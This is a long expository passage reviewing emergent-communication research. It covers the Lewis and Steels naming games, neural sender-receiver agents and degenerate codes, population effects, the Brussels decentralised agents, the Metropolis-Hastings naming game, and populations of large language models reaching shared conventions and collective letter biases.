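The agents' internal representations had changed to suit the game. Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated the similarity between each agent's representations of every pair of images. The sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other but only at 0.33 with those of the vision network. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the vision network but −0.27 in the sender. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone was 0.02 in the vision network and 0.94 in the sender.

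Bouchacourt and Baroni infer that the agents had extracted no information about concepts, but their own table suggests a weaker conclusion. The agents still succeeded 83% of the time when they saw different photographs that had little in common except the concepts. The noise test shows that they could also succeed without concepts, so success in the game is not evidence that their words had human-like meanings. Success with different photographs was also less reliable than the original results suggest, since only 19 of 100 training runs reached 80%.

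### Long messages for common things

In every human language that linguists have studied, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether networks would develop it too. Their sender had to identify 1,000 inputs, the most common of which appeared 1,000 times as often as the rarest, with messages of up to 30 symbols. These are the average lengths with an alphabet of 40, weighted by how often each message occurs:

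| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| Arabic | 3.14 |
| English | 3.68 |
| Networks with a penalty for length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks without a penalty | 29.40 |

The networks reversed the human pattern of using shorter words for more frequent meanings. Nearly all their messages were close to the maximum length, and the most frequent inputs got the longest ones, often with the same symbol repeated many times.

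To find the cause, Chaabouni and colleagues examined the two networks before training. The untrained sender did not favor long messages, and its output resembled random typing. But long messages produced more distinct responses in the untrained receiver, so they were easier to tell apart. People try to be understood while also saving effort, but the sender's reward did not depend on message length. When the experimenters subtracted a small amount of reward for each symbol, frequent inputs got short messages, although fewer training runs succeeded. If the penalty was too large, the agents did not learn to communicate at all.

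This problem cannot arise in Steels's models because their agents treat a word as an indivisible unit of no particular length. Storing a lexicon in a table builds in some properties that a neural network learns only if the game rewards them.

### Harder games

Later remedies mostly changed the game so that a degenerate code would fail. In 2020, Mathieu Rita and colleagues obtained message lengths closer to the human pattern by pairing a sender that avoids long messages with a receiver that tries to guess before the message ends.

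In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) increased the number of images from which the receiver must choose. The sender in their game sees only the target, so it cannot describe it by comparison with the other images, as in "the brighter one". The researchers trained sender-receiver pairs with 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates and tested them on new images. With 16 candidates in the test, all the pairs scored above 99.7%. This easy test hid differences between the codes that appeared with 1,024 candidates, when the pairs trained with 64, 256 and 1,024 candidates scored 87%, 93% and 96% respectively.

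Training was initially unstable in hard games. With 1,024 candidates, average training accuracy was only 76%, but it rose to 98% after the experimenters added a term that kept the sender's behavior from changing too quickly.

In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni trained both agents from scratch, without the ready-made vision network. The resulting code was partly interpretable and worked for kinds of object not seen in training. In the experiments described earlier, networks also developed efficient colour names, though not always human-like ones. Degenerate codes are therefore a result of particular games, not a fixed limit of neural agents, but researchers still need to check what a successful code expresses.

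### More agents

Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, returned to studying populations of agents, each of which could both speak and listen. Two partners each saw half of an image, exchanged messages, and then both had to pick the right caption out of ten. To test whether an agent understood its own way of speaking, the experimenters had it play with a copy of itself.

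Two agents that had trained together succeeded with each other, but each succeeded only at the chance rate of 10% when paired with a copy of itself. Each had its own code, which the other had learned to understand. In groups of three or more, agents did as well with copies of themselves as with their partners, so each group shared one language. This is probably because each hearer has to understand several speakers, which is easier if they all speak alike.

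Agents in groups of two to ten needed an average of 150,000 to 200,000 games each to reach 75% success, regardless of group size. Graesser and colleagues contrast this with the minimal naming game, in which the number of games per agent grows as √*N*. The difference is less surprising given that agents in the minimal game spend much of their time eliminating about *N*/2 invented words, while the agents in these groups invented none. Ten agents are also too few to show how learning time grows in a large population.

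Graesser and colleagues then brought together groups that had each developed a language. When a few members of two groups of ten began to talk to each other, even agents who had never met anyone from the other group learned to understand that group, with up to about 66% success. The larger group's language usually replaced the smaller group's, while groups of equal size developed a new, simpler language. In a chain of groups, neighbours understood each other better than distant groups did.

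Other researchers asked whether a larger population produces a better language, as it seems to among people. In one experiment that divided 150 people into groups of different sizes, the larger groups created simpler and more consistent languages. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, looked for the same effect with equal numbers of senders and receivers that the program paired at random. The objects had four attributes with four possible values each, and the sender described them in up to ten symbols. As the population grew, the languages did not improve on any of four measures:

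- how similar the senders' messages were
- how consistently a sender used one message for an object
- whether similar objects got similar messages
- how well the agents handled new objects

In their much larger game with photographs, Chaabouni and colleagues also found "little to no systematic benefit" from more agents.

Rita and colleagues blame the uniformity of the populations, in which every agent learned at the same speed. They first varied the speeds in a population of two senders and two receivers. Receivers that learn fast will adapt to almost any code a sender uses, but a sender has to adapt to receivers that learn slowly, so two senders facing the same slow receivers develop similar languages. The languages that developed with slow receivers were better on all four measures.

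They then gave each agent a random speed. Now larger populations did have more similar senders, more consistent messages and more regular languages, and their results varied less from run to run. A larger population is more likely to contain some very slow receivers, which may force the senders to simplify. But none of the large mixed populations beat the best small one with well-chosen speeds. Size thus helped mainly by making a useful combination of agents more likely, which an experimenter could also choose directly.

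Adding agents alone brings little benefit because it does not change what the game rewards. Each new agent learns in the same way as the others, and the networks have enough capacity for irregular codes. Chaabouni and colleagues allowed about ten trillion possible messages for 1.4 million images, so no shortage of messages pushed their agents towards a more systematic code. People, by contrast, have limited memories and may be unable to learn everyone's peculiarities in a large group.

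Chaabouni and colleagues found two ways to make use of a population. In one, the receivers vote on the answer. In the other, the program regularly compares several senders' success and trains the rest to imitate the best. Both methods gave more robust results than a single pair, but they need information from many agents at once, which Steels had ruled out. Paul Michel and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, instead divided the population into fixed pairs and limited how far agents from different pairs adapted to each other. This produced more compositional languages, in which parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning, and helped agents understand others they had not trained with.

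That last measure is closer to Steels's original question than language quality is, and population size may affect it more. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) reports that in a game where agents communicate with sketches, larger populations improve understanding between agents who have never met.

### What this research took from Steels

Deep-learning papers regularly cite Steels, but they usually take the game from Lewis and the training from reinforcement learning.

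| Paper | Where its game comes from | What it cites Steels for |
|---|---|---|
| Lazaridou and colleagues, 2016 | Lewis | one of four examples of similar studies |
| Havrylov and Titov, 2017 | Lewis | earlier work on agents that invent a code |
| Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018 | Lewis | earlier work without realistic images |
| Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019 | Lewis | no citation |
| Rita and colleagues, 2022 | Lewis | simulations as a way to study how language evolves |
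| Chaabouni and colleagues, 2022 | Lewis | language evolution as a route to interactive AI |

*Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (2017) credits its predecessors more equally, naming Lewis, the philosopher Brian Skyrms, and Steels and Loetzsch together as the line of research it continues. Havrylov and Titov also cite the minimal naming game, and Graesser and colleagues compare their results with it. But none of these papers adopts association scores, invented words or pointing after a failure. Lazaridou and colleagues say their approach differs because they aimed to build practical AI that could eventually talk with people.

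Bouchacourt and Baroni's contrast with earlier work is only partly fair, because the agents in the Talking Heads experiment had already viewed real scenes through cameras. Those scenes were, however, far simpler than photographs of 463 kinds of object.

Recent surveys treat the subject as a branch of deep learning. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) offer a taxonomy of it in *Emergent Language*. In *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, Boldt and Mortensen (2024) define the field as the study of how language-like communication arises in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning, a definition that leaves out Steels's own experiments. They also argue that researchers need to explain what the work is useful for, because the appeal of watching a language emerge is not enough. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent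 Communication* (2026) returns to Steels's arrangement, training populations of up to 1,000 neural networks in which every agent both speaks and listens.

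## Populations of neural agents that both speak and listen

In 2026, researchers at Steels's own university in Brussels returned to his arrangement. Researchers there had by then been arguing for six years that work with neural networks left out the conditions that had made his language games informative.

### What the usual shortcuts remove

In *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Van Eecke and Beuls (2020) argued that language games fit naturally into *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which several programs learn at once from rewards that depend on what the others do. In both, agents repeat a task, keep what works and drop what fails. Steels's conditions are all compatible with this framework, but many deep-learning experiments ignored some of them because they were designed to solve a particular task.

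Botoko Ekila (2024), in *Emergence of Linguistic Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems Through Situated Communicative Interactions*, lists three common shortcuts, each of which removes something from the original question:

- **Two agents.** Any code that a pair settles on is at once the code of the whole population, so no word has to spread.
- **Central learning.** Agents that learn through a gradient from their partner may be unable to learn from a person, or from a robot that someone else controls.
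- **Fixed roles.** A receiver never says the words it has learned, so what it learns has no direct effect on how anyone speaks.

Van Eecke and Beuls accept that such choices are not a problem in themselves, but they object that the resulting languages lack qualities of human languages, such as the ability to adapt when the task or surroundings change. They also want agents to be able to add new words at any time, which a fixed set of symbols rules out.

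### The naming game as a reinforcement-learning problem

In *Language games meet multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Van Eecke, Beuls and colleagues (2022) attributed the lack of contact between language-game research and multi-agent reinforcement learning to differences in terminology. They matched the terms and reformulated the naming game as a reinforcement-learning experiment, in which the topic is the agent's state, the word is its action, and success is the reward. An association table then records how well each action has worked in each state.

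Lateral inhibition is harder to translate, because a reward normally changes only the value of the action that earned it. Words can still compete through the way an agent chooses among them. In *Stability and Evolution of Synonyms and Homonyms in Signaling Game* (2022), an agent gives each word for an object a weight, and adds 1 to it after a success. The probability of choosing a word is proportional to its weight raised to a power α. Suppose that *bako* has a weight of 6 and *tiru* a weight of 4, and that *bako* then succeeds once:

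| | α = 1, before | α = 1, after | α = 2, before | α = 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *bako* | 60% | 64% | 69% | 75% |
| *tiru* | 40% | 36% | 31% | 25% |

The weight of *tiru* is still 4, but the agent says it less often because the probabilities have to add up to 1. With α at 1, agents choose words in proportion to their weights, as in the runs where neither of Kaplan's two names won. With α at 2, they choose the stronger word more often than its share of the total weight, much like De Vylder's amplifying agents.

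Shearer's *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* also obtains lateral inhibition without adding a rule for it. Its agents choose through a series of yes-or-no decisions, and Shearer proves that they always reach a perfect code if there are as many signals as states.

### Meanings that belong to words

In 2024, Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues showed in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* that a population could develop linguistic conventions without any of the three shortcuts. Their agents are not neural networks. Each keeps a list of words with scores, as Steels's agents did, and invents a word when it needs one. Each word is stored with its own meaning, so the agents don't keep a separate list of meanings.

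For every sensor, a word stores a typical value μ, a spread σ and a weight ω for how much that sensor matters. If *xᵢ* is the value that sensor *i* reads for an object, the word fits the object to this degree:

similarity = Σᵢ (ωᵢ / Σₖ ωₖ) × exp(−|*xᵢ* − μᵢ| / σᵢ)

The *discriminative power* of a word is its similarity to the topic minus its similarity to the closest other object. The speaker multiplies this by the word's score and says the word with the highest result. Suppose that the topic has a size of 0.25 and a redness of 0.7, and the only other object has a size of 0.4 and a redness of 0.5:

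| | *bako* | *tiru* |
|---|---|---|
| Size: typical value, spread, weight | 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Redness: typical value, spread, weight | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 |
| Similarity to the topic | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Similarity to the other object | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Discriminative power | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Score | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Discriminative power × score | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The speaker says *bako*, roughly "small", although *tiru*, roughly "red", has the higher score. In another scene it might call the same object *tiru*.

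After a success, both agents raise the score of the word they used by 0.1. They also lower the score of each other word that would have singled out the topic, by 0.02 multiplied by how similar its meaning is to that of the word used. A near-synonym of *bako* therefore loses almost 0.02, while *tiru* loses much less because it means something else. The 1998 rule would have lowered the score of every other word for the topic by 0.1.

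The agents also adjust the word's meaning. They update the typical values and spreads to include the topic, and give more weight to the sensors that best set it apart. A new word gives every sensor a weight of 0.5. One step up raises it to 0.62, but one step down lowers it to 0.08, so a word soon loses the sensors that do not help. After a misunderstanding, both agents lower the word's score by 0.1, and the hearer adapts its meaning to the topic.

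Ten agents played a million games on each of three datasets, with three to ten objects in each scene. They then succeeded in over 99.5% of games on new scenes, and two agents would have used the same word in 88% to 94% of cases. Each agent used about 50 words. One agent used *demoxu* mostly for small spheres. In a run on chemical measurements of wine, *zapose* meant a residual sugar content of about 12 grams per litre, or medium sweet.

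### Agents with different sensors

The agents never exchange sensor readings, so they should be able to share words even if their sensors differ. Botoko Ekila and colleagues tested this with scenes of geometric objects, which the agents perceived through up to 20 sensors:

| Condition | Success | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 sensors | 99.7% | 93.9% |
| The same 10 sensors for every agent | 99.6% | 92.8% |
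| A random 19 for each agent | 98.5% | 89.7% |
| A random 10 for each agent | 85.6% | 59.0% |
| Each agent loses one sensor halfway | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Each agent loses 10 sensors halfway | 90.0% | 66.6% |
| Sensors with a large constant error | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| Sensors with a large error that changes every game | 87.0% | 46.6% |

Halving the number of sensors did almost no harm when all agents had the same ones, so the difficulty comes from agents having different sensors. An agent without a colour sensor cannot learn *tiru* as "red" and has to attach the word to whatever else the red objects have in common. Coherence fell further than success in all these conditions. Agents preferred words that suited their own sensors but could often understand the words that others preferred.

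A constant error had no effect because each agent learns its words from its own readings. If a sensor always reads 0.3 too high, the typical values in the agent's words are also 0.3 too high. The changing error is milder than its size suggests because, as Botoko Ekila and colleagues describe it, it shifts all of a sensor's readings in a game by the same amount, which would leave the differences between the objects intact.

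They also conclude that a language formed before a breakdown remains useful afterwards. Agents that lost ten sensors did better than those that had only ever had ten, with 90% success against 86%. When agents lost only one sensor, the two groups were practically equal.

In a final test, the agents moved from the geometric objects to the wines and then back. Their success with the objects was 99.6% both before and after the million games about wine. A neural network often loses an old skill while learning a new one, but these agents store each word separately. But the test was easy, because objects and wines have no measurements in common, so words for one could hardly interfere with words for the other.

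### A matrix of objects and symbols

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, by Maxime Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila, Van Eecke and Beuls, applies the same approach to neural networks. Two agents from the population play a guessing game in which the speaker chooses one of 100 symbols.

Each agent has two small networks. One turns an object into a list of 64 numbers, and the other does the same for a symbol. To find out how well a symbol fits an object, the agent multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by √64. Doing this for every object and symbol gives a matrix like the one below, which has invented values and only three symbols:

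| | *bako* | *tiru* | *mefa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball (topic) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Cup | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Box | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Discrimination score | −0.04 | 0.60 | −1.24 |
| Probability of saying it | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.0% |

*Bako* fits the ball best, but it fits the cup almost as well. The speaker therefore calculates a discrimination score for each symbol *w*:

δ(*w*) = sim(topic, *w*) − log Σ exp(sim(other object, *w*))

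The sum covers the other objects in the scene, and its logarithm smoothly approximates the highest of their similarities. A *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each score by a temperature of 0.1, taking the exponential and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The low temperature makes the speaker choose *tiru* almost every time.

The hearer uses its own matrix to pick the object that best fits the symbol. If its matrix were the same as the speaker's, it would pick the ball when it heard *tiru*.

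In larger scenes, speakers needed to compare the topic with the other objects. When they considered only how well a symbol fitted the topic, the agents succeeded about 10% of the time with ten everyday photographs, the same as guessing.

### How a game changes both agents

Each agent computes its own error, called a *loss*, and adjusts its own weights to reduce it. No gradient passes between the agents. If π(*w*) is the probability that an agent would say the symbol *w* for the topic, and *p*(topic) is the probability that the hearer gives to the right object, the losses are

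speaker's loss = −*R* × log π(*w*)

hearer's loss = −log *p*(topic) − 0.2 × log π(*w*)

*R* is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. The speaker's rule is REINFORCE without a baseline, so a speaker learns nothing from a failed game. The first part of the hearer's loss trains the hearer to understand the symbol. The second part, the *imitation term*, uses the hearer's own π and trains the hearer to say the same symbol when it next describes such an object.

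Suppose a speaker says *bako*, *tiru* and *mefa* with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and *bako* succeeds. The adjustment changes their discrimination scores in the proportions +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. The strongest rival, *tiru*, loses the most. The adjustment shrinks as *bako* approaches certainty, whereas every step in the scored naming game has the same size.

### Whether the matrix is an association table

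Toquebiau and colleagues do not compare their matrix with Steels's table, but the resemblance is close. In both cases, a speaker reads along a row and a hearer reads down a column. The effects of a successful game also match in most respects:

| Link | Scored naming game (1998) | Neural agents |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and the word used | both agents strengthen it | both agents strengthen it |
| Topic and other words | the speaker weakens it | the speaker weakens it, and so does the hearer if it imitates |
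| Other objects and the word used | the hearer weakens it | both agents weaken it |
| Other objects and other words | no change | the speaker strengthens it, and so does the hearer if it imitates |

The second and third rows show lateral inhibition against synonyms and homonyms. Steels had to write a rule for each, but here both follow from the softmax, because its probabilities must add up to 1. Toquebiau and colleagues call this effect "punishing competitors" when they derive the losses, without mentioning lateral inhibition.

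Removing the imitation term tests part of this comparison, since the hearer then no longer weakens synonyms directly. With two-object scenes from everyday photographs, success stayed at 99%, but coherence fell from 94% to 54%. With colours, coherence fell from 93% to 76%. Imitation also strengthens the speaker's symbol, so these results do not show how much of the benefit comes from weakening its synonyms.

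The resemblance holds only within a single scene. A table keeps its numbers from one game to the next, but the networks recompute the matrix for each game. For the two-object photographs, an agent has about 52,000 weights, while a table with a cell for every pairing of the roughly 50,000 objects with the 100 symbols would need about five million numbers. The networks therefore cannot treat every object separately and have to generalise, as the earlier ones did.

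### The same success with and without a shared language

Toquebiau and colleagues then tested the objection to fixed roles. They compared ten agents who took turns in both roles with a population of five permanent speakers and five permanent hearers. The scenes consisted of ten photographs of celebrities' faces, and training continued until each population succeeded in 95% of games:

| | Agents swap roles | Fixed roles |
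|---|---|---|
| Success | 95% | 95% |
| Games needed | about 500,000 | about 20 million |
| Coherence | 74% | 16% |

Coherence here is the probability that two randomly chosen speakers use the same symbol for the same face in the same scene. With fixed roles, each speaker kept its own vocabulary, and the hearers learned all five vocabularies. The speakers used different words for most meanings, as British and American speakers do with *pavement* and *sidewalk*.

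The permanent hearers had no reason to imitate, since they never spoke, so the comparison above combines two differences. Further runs of two million games separate them:

| Faces, after two million games | Success | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles, with imitation | 97% | 83% |
| Swapped roles, without imitation | 99% | 68% |
| Fixed roles, with imitation | 86% | 19% |
| Fixed roles, without imitation | 89% | 14% |

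Swapping roles accounts for most of the difference. An agent uses the same two networks to speak and to listen, so even without imitation, learning to understand a symbol also makes the agent more likely to say it. Steels's agents had a similar link because they used one table for both roles. The experiment does not show what would happen if agents swapped roles but had separate networks for speaking and listening, just as Hurford's agents had separate tables.

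The size of the gap also depends on the number of symbols. With fixed roles, coherence was 81% when the agents had 10 symbols, but 6% when they had 500. Speakers with few symbols can hardly avoid using the same ones, though 10 were too few for the agents to do well at the task.

The Brussels critique is therefore right that fixed roles can remove the pressure towards a common language. But populations with fixed roles do not necessarily stay divided. Rita and colleagues found that speakers became more alike when they had to adapt to hearers who learned slowly.

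Toquebiau and colleagues also claim, too broadly, that theirs is the first work to train populations of such two-way agents in a fully distributed way without human language. Hutchins and Hazlehurst's four networks of 1995 also spoke and listened, and each changed only its own weights, although their hearers did not have to pick out an object. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) reports interchangeable roles among neural agents that forage together. The Brussels model is new mainly in combining these conditions with photographs and a large population.

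### From ten agents to a thousand

To test larger groups, Toquebiau and colleagues gave every agent an average of 100,000 games with the two-object photographs:

| Agents | Total games | Success | Coherence | Average games per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 | 99.0% | 91.2% | about 11,000 |
| 100 | 5 million | 97.4% | 91.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 95.9% | 92.0% | about 100 |

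The last column follows from the number of possible pairs. In the largest group, a given pair of agents met only about 100 times, so they had little chance to learn each other's peculiarities. Yet coherence was as high as in the group of ten. Success was slightly lower, and its curve suggests that the larger groups needed more time to reach the same level.

As with Graesser and colleagues' groups, comparing these agents directly with the minimal naming game would be misleading because they have no invented words to eliminate.

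Newcomers learned a language faster when it was more coherent. The experimenters trained groups of 100 agents on colours, with different amounts of imitation, until they reached 95% success. They then added one new agent, which only listened, to each group. The newcomer needed about 10,000 games to reach 95% success in groups that had not imitated, but fewer than 5,000 in groups with the strongest imitation. Agents in the more coherent groups used fewer symbols and used them more consistently, so the newcomer had less to learn.

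This resembles the case of a-26 in Steels's first simulation, but it is a narrower test because the new agent did not speak and no agent left. The experiment therefore does not show whether the language would survive a steady replacement of its speakers. On the face photographs, giving the imitation term full weight raised coherence from 83% to 87% but lowered success from 97% to 89%.

### Learning after every conversation

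Neural networks usually learn in *batches*. Two agents play, for instance, 32 games and then make a single adjustment based on the average result. This makes training more stable, but the agents cannot use the result of any game until the batch is over.

Toquebiau and colleagues trained 100 agents on faces for ten million games, with batch sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 500. Both success and coherence fell as the batches grew, even though they chose the best learning rate for each size. Each agent played about 200,000 games, so with batches of 500 it adjusted its weights only about 400 times, each time after a long series of games with one partner.

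To separate these two effects, the experimenters kept the long series but let the agents learn after each game. Success still fell as the series grew longer, so meeting the same partner for too long was harmful even without delayed learning. For series of 10 and 100 games, however, these agents did better than those that learned in batches, so delayed learning also did harm. Steels's agents avoided both problems because they changed partners and updated their tables after every game.

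### One hundred symbols and no new words

Agents in this model cannot invent words. Each starts with all 100 symbols and random weights, so it already tends somewhat to use every symbol for something. The population then abandons most of them. In its final language, about 36 symbols for faces, 9 for colours and 4 for the two-object photographs made up 95% of what the agents said. With faces, the number stayed between 31 and 35 when the experimenters varied the number of available symbols from 35 to 500.

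Reducing a shared set of symbols to a useful size is a different problem from spreading a newly invented word. Toquebiau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't study invention with a fixed set, and suggest using networks that can add symbols during a run. Botoko Ekila and colleagues' agents can already add words, because each word in their model is a separate entry in a list.

Like the two-symbol codes of Lazaridou and colleagues, the four symbols for everyday photographs seem to have worked too well to stand for fixed classes of objects. If they had stood for four equally common classes and the objects had been paired at random, success could not have exceeded 87.5%, but it was 99.6%. This limit is only approximate because the two objects in a real photograph are not a random pair. Still, the agents probably used the symbols partly to compare the two objects. The symbols for faces were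 easier to interpret, although each matched a group of features rather than a single one. One was associated with smiling, young and blond people, and another with older, grey-haired men.

All the agents also received the same description of each image from a ready-made vision network. *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) used a network of the same type and found that agents agreed on words mainly because they shared its way of representing images, and that talking to each other only refined the agreement. Shared vision may have made high coherence easier to reach, but it cannot explain the difference between 74% and 16%, because both populations had it. Toquebiau and colleagues did not test agents with different sensors, although Botoko Ekila and colleagues had done so earlier.

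### A hearer that can refuse a word

In all these models, agents find out whether a game has succeeded. Tadahiro Taniguchi and colleagues in Japan developed a game without this information, the *Metropolis-Hastings naming game*. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (2023) describes its steps:

1. Two agents look at the same object, and each forms its own internal impression of it, called a *percept*.
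2. The speaker draws a word at random according to how probable it considers each word for its own percept.
3. The hearer accepts or rejects the word, and then updates its beliefs.
4. The agents swap roles.

The hearer already has a word of its own for the object. It accepts the speaker's word with probability

*r* = min(1, *P*(*x* | speaker's word) / *P*(*x* | hearer's word))

Here *x* is the hearer's percept, and *P*(*x* | word) is how likely the hearer considers that percept if the word applies. If the percept is at least as likely under the speaker's word as under the hearer's own, the hearer always accepts the speaker's word. If it is only a quarter as likely, the hearer accepts the word with probability 1/4. All the quantities in the rule come from the hearer's own memory.

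The rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to compute directly. The algorithm proposes a new value and accepts it with a probability that depends on two distributions, the target *T* and the proposal *Q*. For a change from *w* to *w*′, this probability is

min(1, [*T*(*w*′) × *Q*(*w*)] / [*T*(*w*) × *Q*(*w*′)])

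*Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (2022) shows that the target in this game, *T*(*w*), is the probability of a word *w* given what both agents perceive, and the proposal, *Q*(*w*), is its probability given only what the speaker perceives. If the two percepts are independent given the word, *T*(*w*) is proportional to *Q*(*w*) × *P*(*x* | *w*), where *x* is what the hearer perceives. The speaker's probabilities then cancel out of the acceptance ratio, which leaves the hearer's rule for accepting a word.

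With fixed beliefs, the words that the hearer holds over a long series of games therefore follow the same probabilities as if one observer had combined the evidence of both agents. Suppose that there are only two words:

| | *bako* | *tiru* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the speaker says it | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| *P*(*x* \| word) for the hearer | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product of the two | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Share of the total | 44% | 56% |

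While the hearer holds *bako*, it hears *tiru* with probability 0.3 and always accepts it. While it holds *tiru*, it hears *bako* with probability 0.7 and accepts it a third of the time, so it switches to *bako* with probability 0.23. In the long run, the hearer holds *bako* 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.30), or 44%, of the time, which matches the probability of *bako* given the combined evidence. Neither agent sees the other's beliefs, so Steels would not call this telepathy.

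The guarantee does not mean that a population will agree on one word. In the example, the hearer would keep switching between *bako* and *tiru* forever if its beliefs did not change. The agents settle on a common word only if learning makes their beliefs more definite, and the acceptance rule alone does not ensure that. The rule also requires speakers to choose words in proportion to their beliefs, a method that kept Kaplan's populations divided. The original game has two players, and the recursive version extends it to three or more.

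The game replaces feedback with *joint attention*, meaning that both agents know which object they are talking about. Andrew Smith's signal redundancy objection therefore applies, but the word is still useful because it conveys how the speaker has classified the object. This can help a hearer whose view is poor or whose sensors differ from the speaker's. In *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026), the word that the hearer accepts or keeps also determines what the hearer does next.

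Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023) tested the rule on people in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*. Participants sorted objects into categories, named them, and decided whether to accept a partner's names. They were more likely to accept a name when the rule gave it a higher probability, and the rule predicted their decisions better than four alternatives, including one with a constant acceptance rate. Okumura and colleagues conclude that people follow the rule "to some extent".

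## Large language models in the naming game

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Agents built from such a model know a human language before their first game, unlike the artificial agents described so far. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of these agents play a version of the naming game to see whether they would settle on a shared name without central control.

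### The prompt

In the main experiments a group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. For each game the program picked two agents at random and sent each a *prompt*, the text to which the model responds. The prompt contained:

- the rules: two players choose a letter at the same time from a list, gain 100 points each if they choose the same one, and lose 50 each if they do not
- the goal, which is to collect as many points as possible for oneself
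- a record of the agent's last five games, with both players' choices and the points, and the agent's total score over those games

The model then named the letter the player should pick. The list usually had ten letters, and the program shuffled it every time so that no letter had an advantage from its position. The prompt described a game of 100 rounds between two players and did not mention a group, although the partner changed from game to game.

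The agents seem to have understood most of this. When Flint Ashery and colleagues questioned them about the rules and the record, their accuracy was nearly always above 80%. Some agents nevertheless treated their partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to make the partner lose points.

The letters in this naming game do not refer to any object, so the hearer has no topic to identify and no letter can have two meanings. The agents also choose letters from a list instead of inventing words. The experiments are therefore relevant to Lewis's problem of how a group settles on one of several equally good options, but they provide little evidence about how a lexicon begins. In Centola and Baronchelli's experiment, by contrast, human participants had a face to name and could type any name they liked.

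### A record in place of a table

The model's weights stay fixed during play. After each game the program adds a line to the agent's record, and once the record holds five games, the program deletes the oldest. The model takes the record as input each time and computes a probability for every letter. Two agents with the same record are therefore identical, and erasing an agent's record returns the agent to its initial state.

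An association table condenses all of an agent's past games into one score per link, so an old success can still count. The text record keeps five games in full and nothing from before them. Steels also wrote the rule that turns a success into a higher score, whereas nobody wrote the rule by which a language model uses its record. That rule comes from training, but experimenters can measure it. These are the probabilities for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, when it had to choose between Q and M after a single game:

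| Agent chose | Partner chose | Probability that the agent now chooses M |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Q | 0.3% |
| M | M | 99.0% |
| Q | M | 95.1% |
| M | Q | 0.5% |

After one game, then, the agent nearly always says whatever its partner has just said.

### Agreement and a bias towards certain letters

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of each model came to agree on one letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 rounds. That is about 30 games per agent if a round is 24 games, as in the team's later work. Success stayed low at first and then rose steeply, much as in the minimal naming game. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

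When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A in their first game, and the groups settled on A. Lewis described a similar case, in which people coordinate because one option stands out. The agents hardly need to communicate to agree, since copies of one model share the same preferences from the start.

The more surprising result came when agents had no clear preference between the available letters. When they could choose only Q or M, their first choices split almost evenly, yet most groups ended up with M. The last two columns of this table show a later test in which some agents never changed their letter.

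| Model | First choices that were M | Runs that ended in M | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a *collective bias*. The evidence for it is strong in the Llama models but weak in Claude. If both letters were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 would still occur about 8% of the time. With the letters F and J, Llama 3 groups chose F in only 24 of 40 runs, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance even more often.

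In Llama 3.1, the bias first appears in an agent's third choice. Suppose an agent has failed twice, each time switching to the letter its partner had just used. It chooses M with a probability of 85% if its partner's latest letter was M, but Q with a probability of only 45% if that letter was Q. Averaged over the eight most likely records of two games, the probability of choosing M is 56%. Agents then encounter M more often, which adds more Ms to their records.

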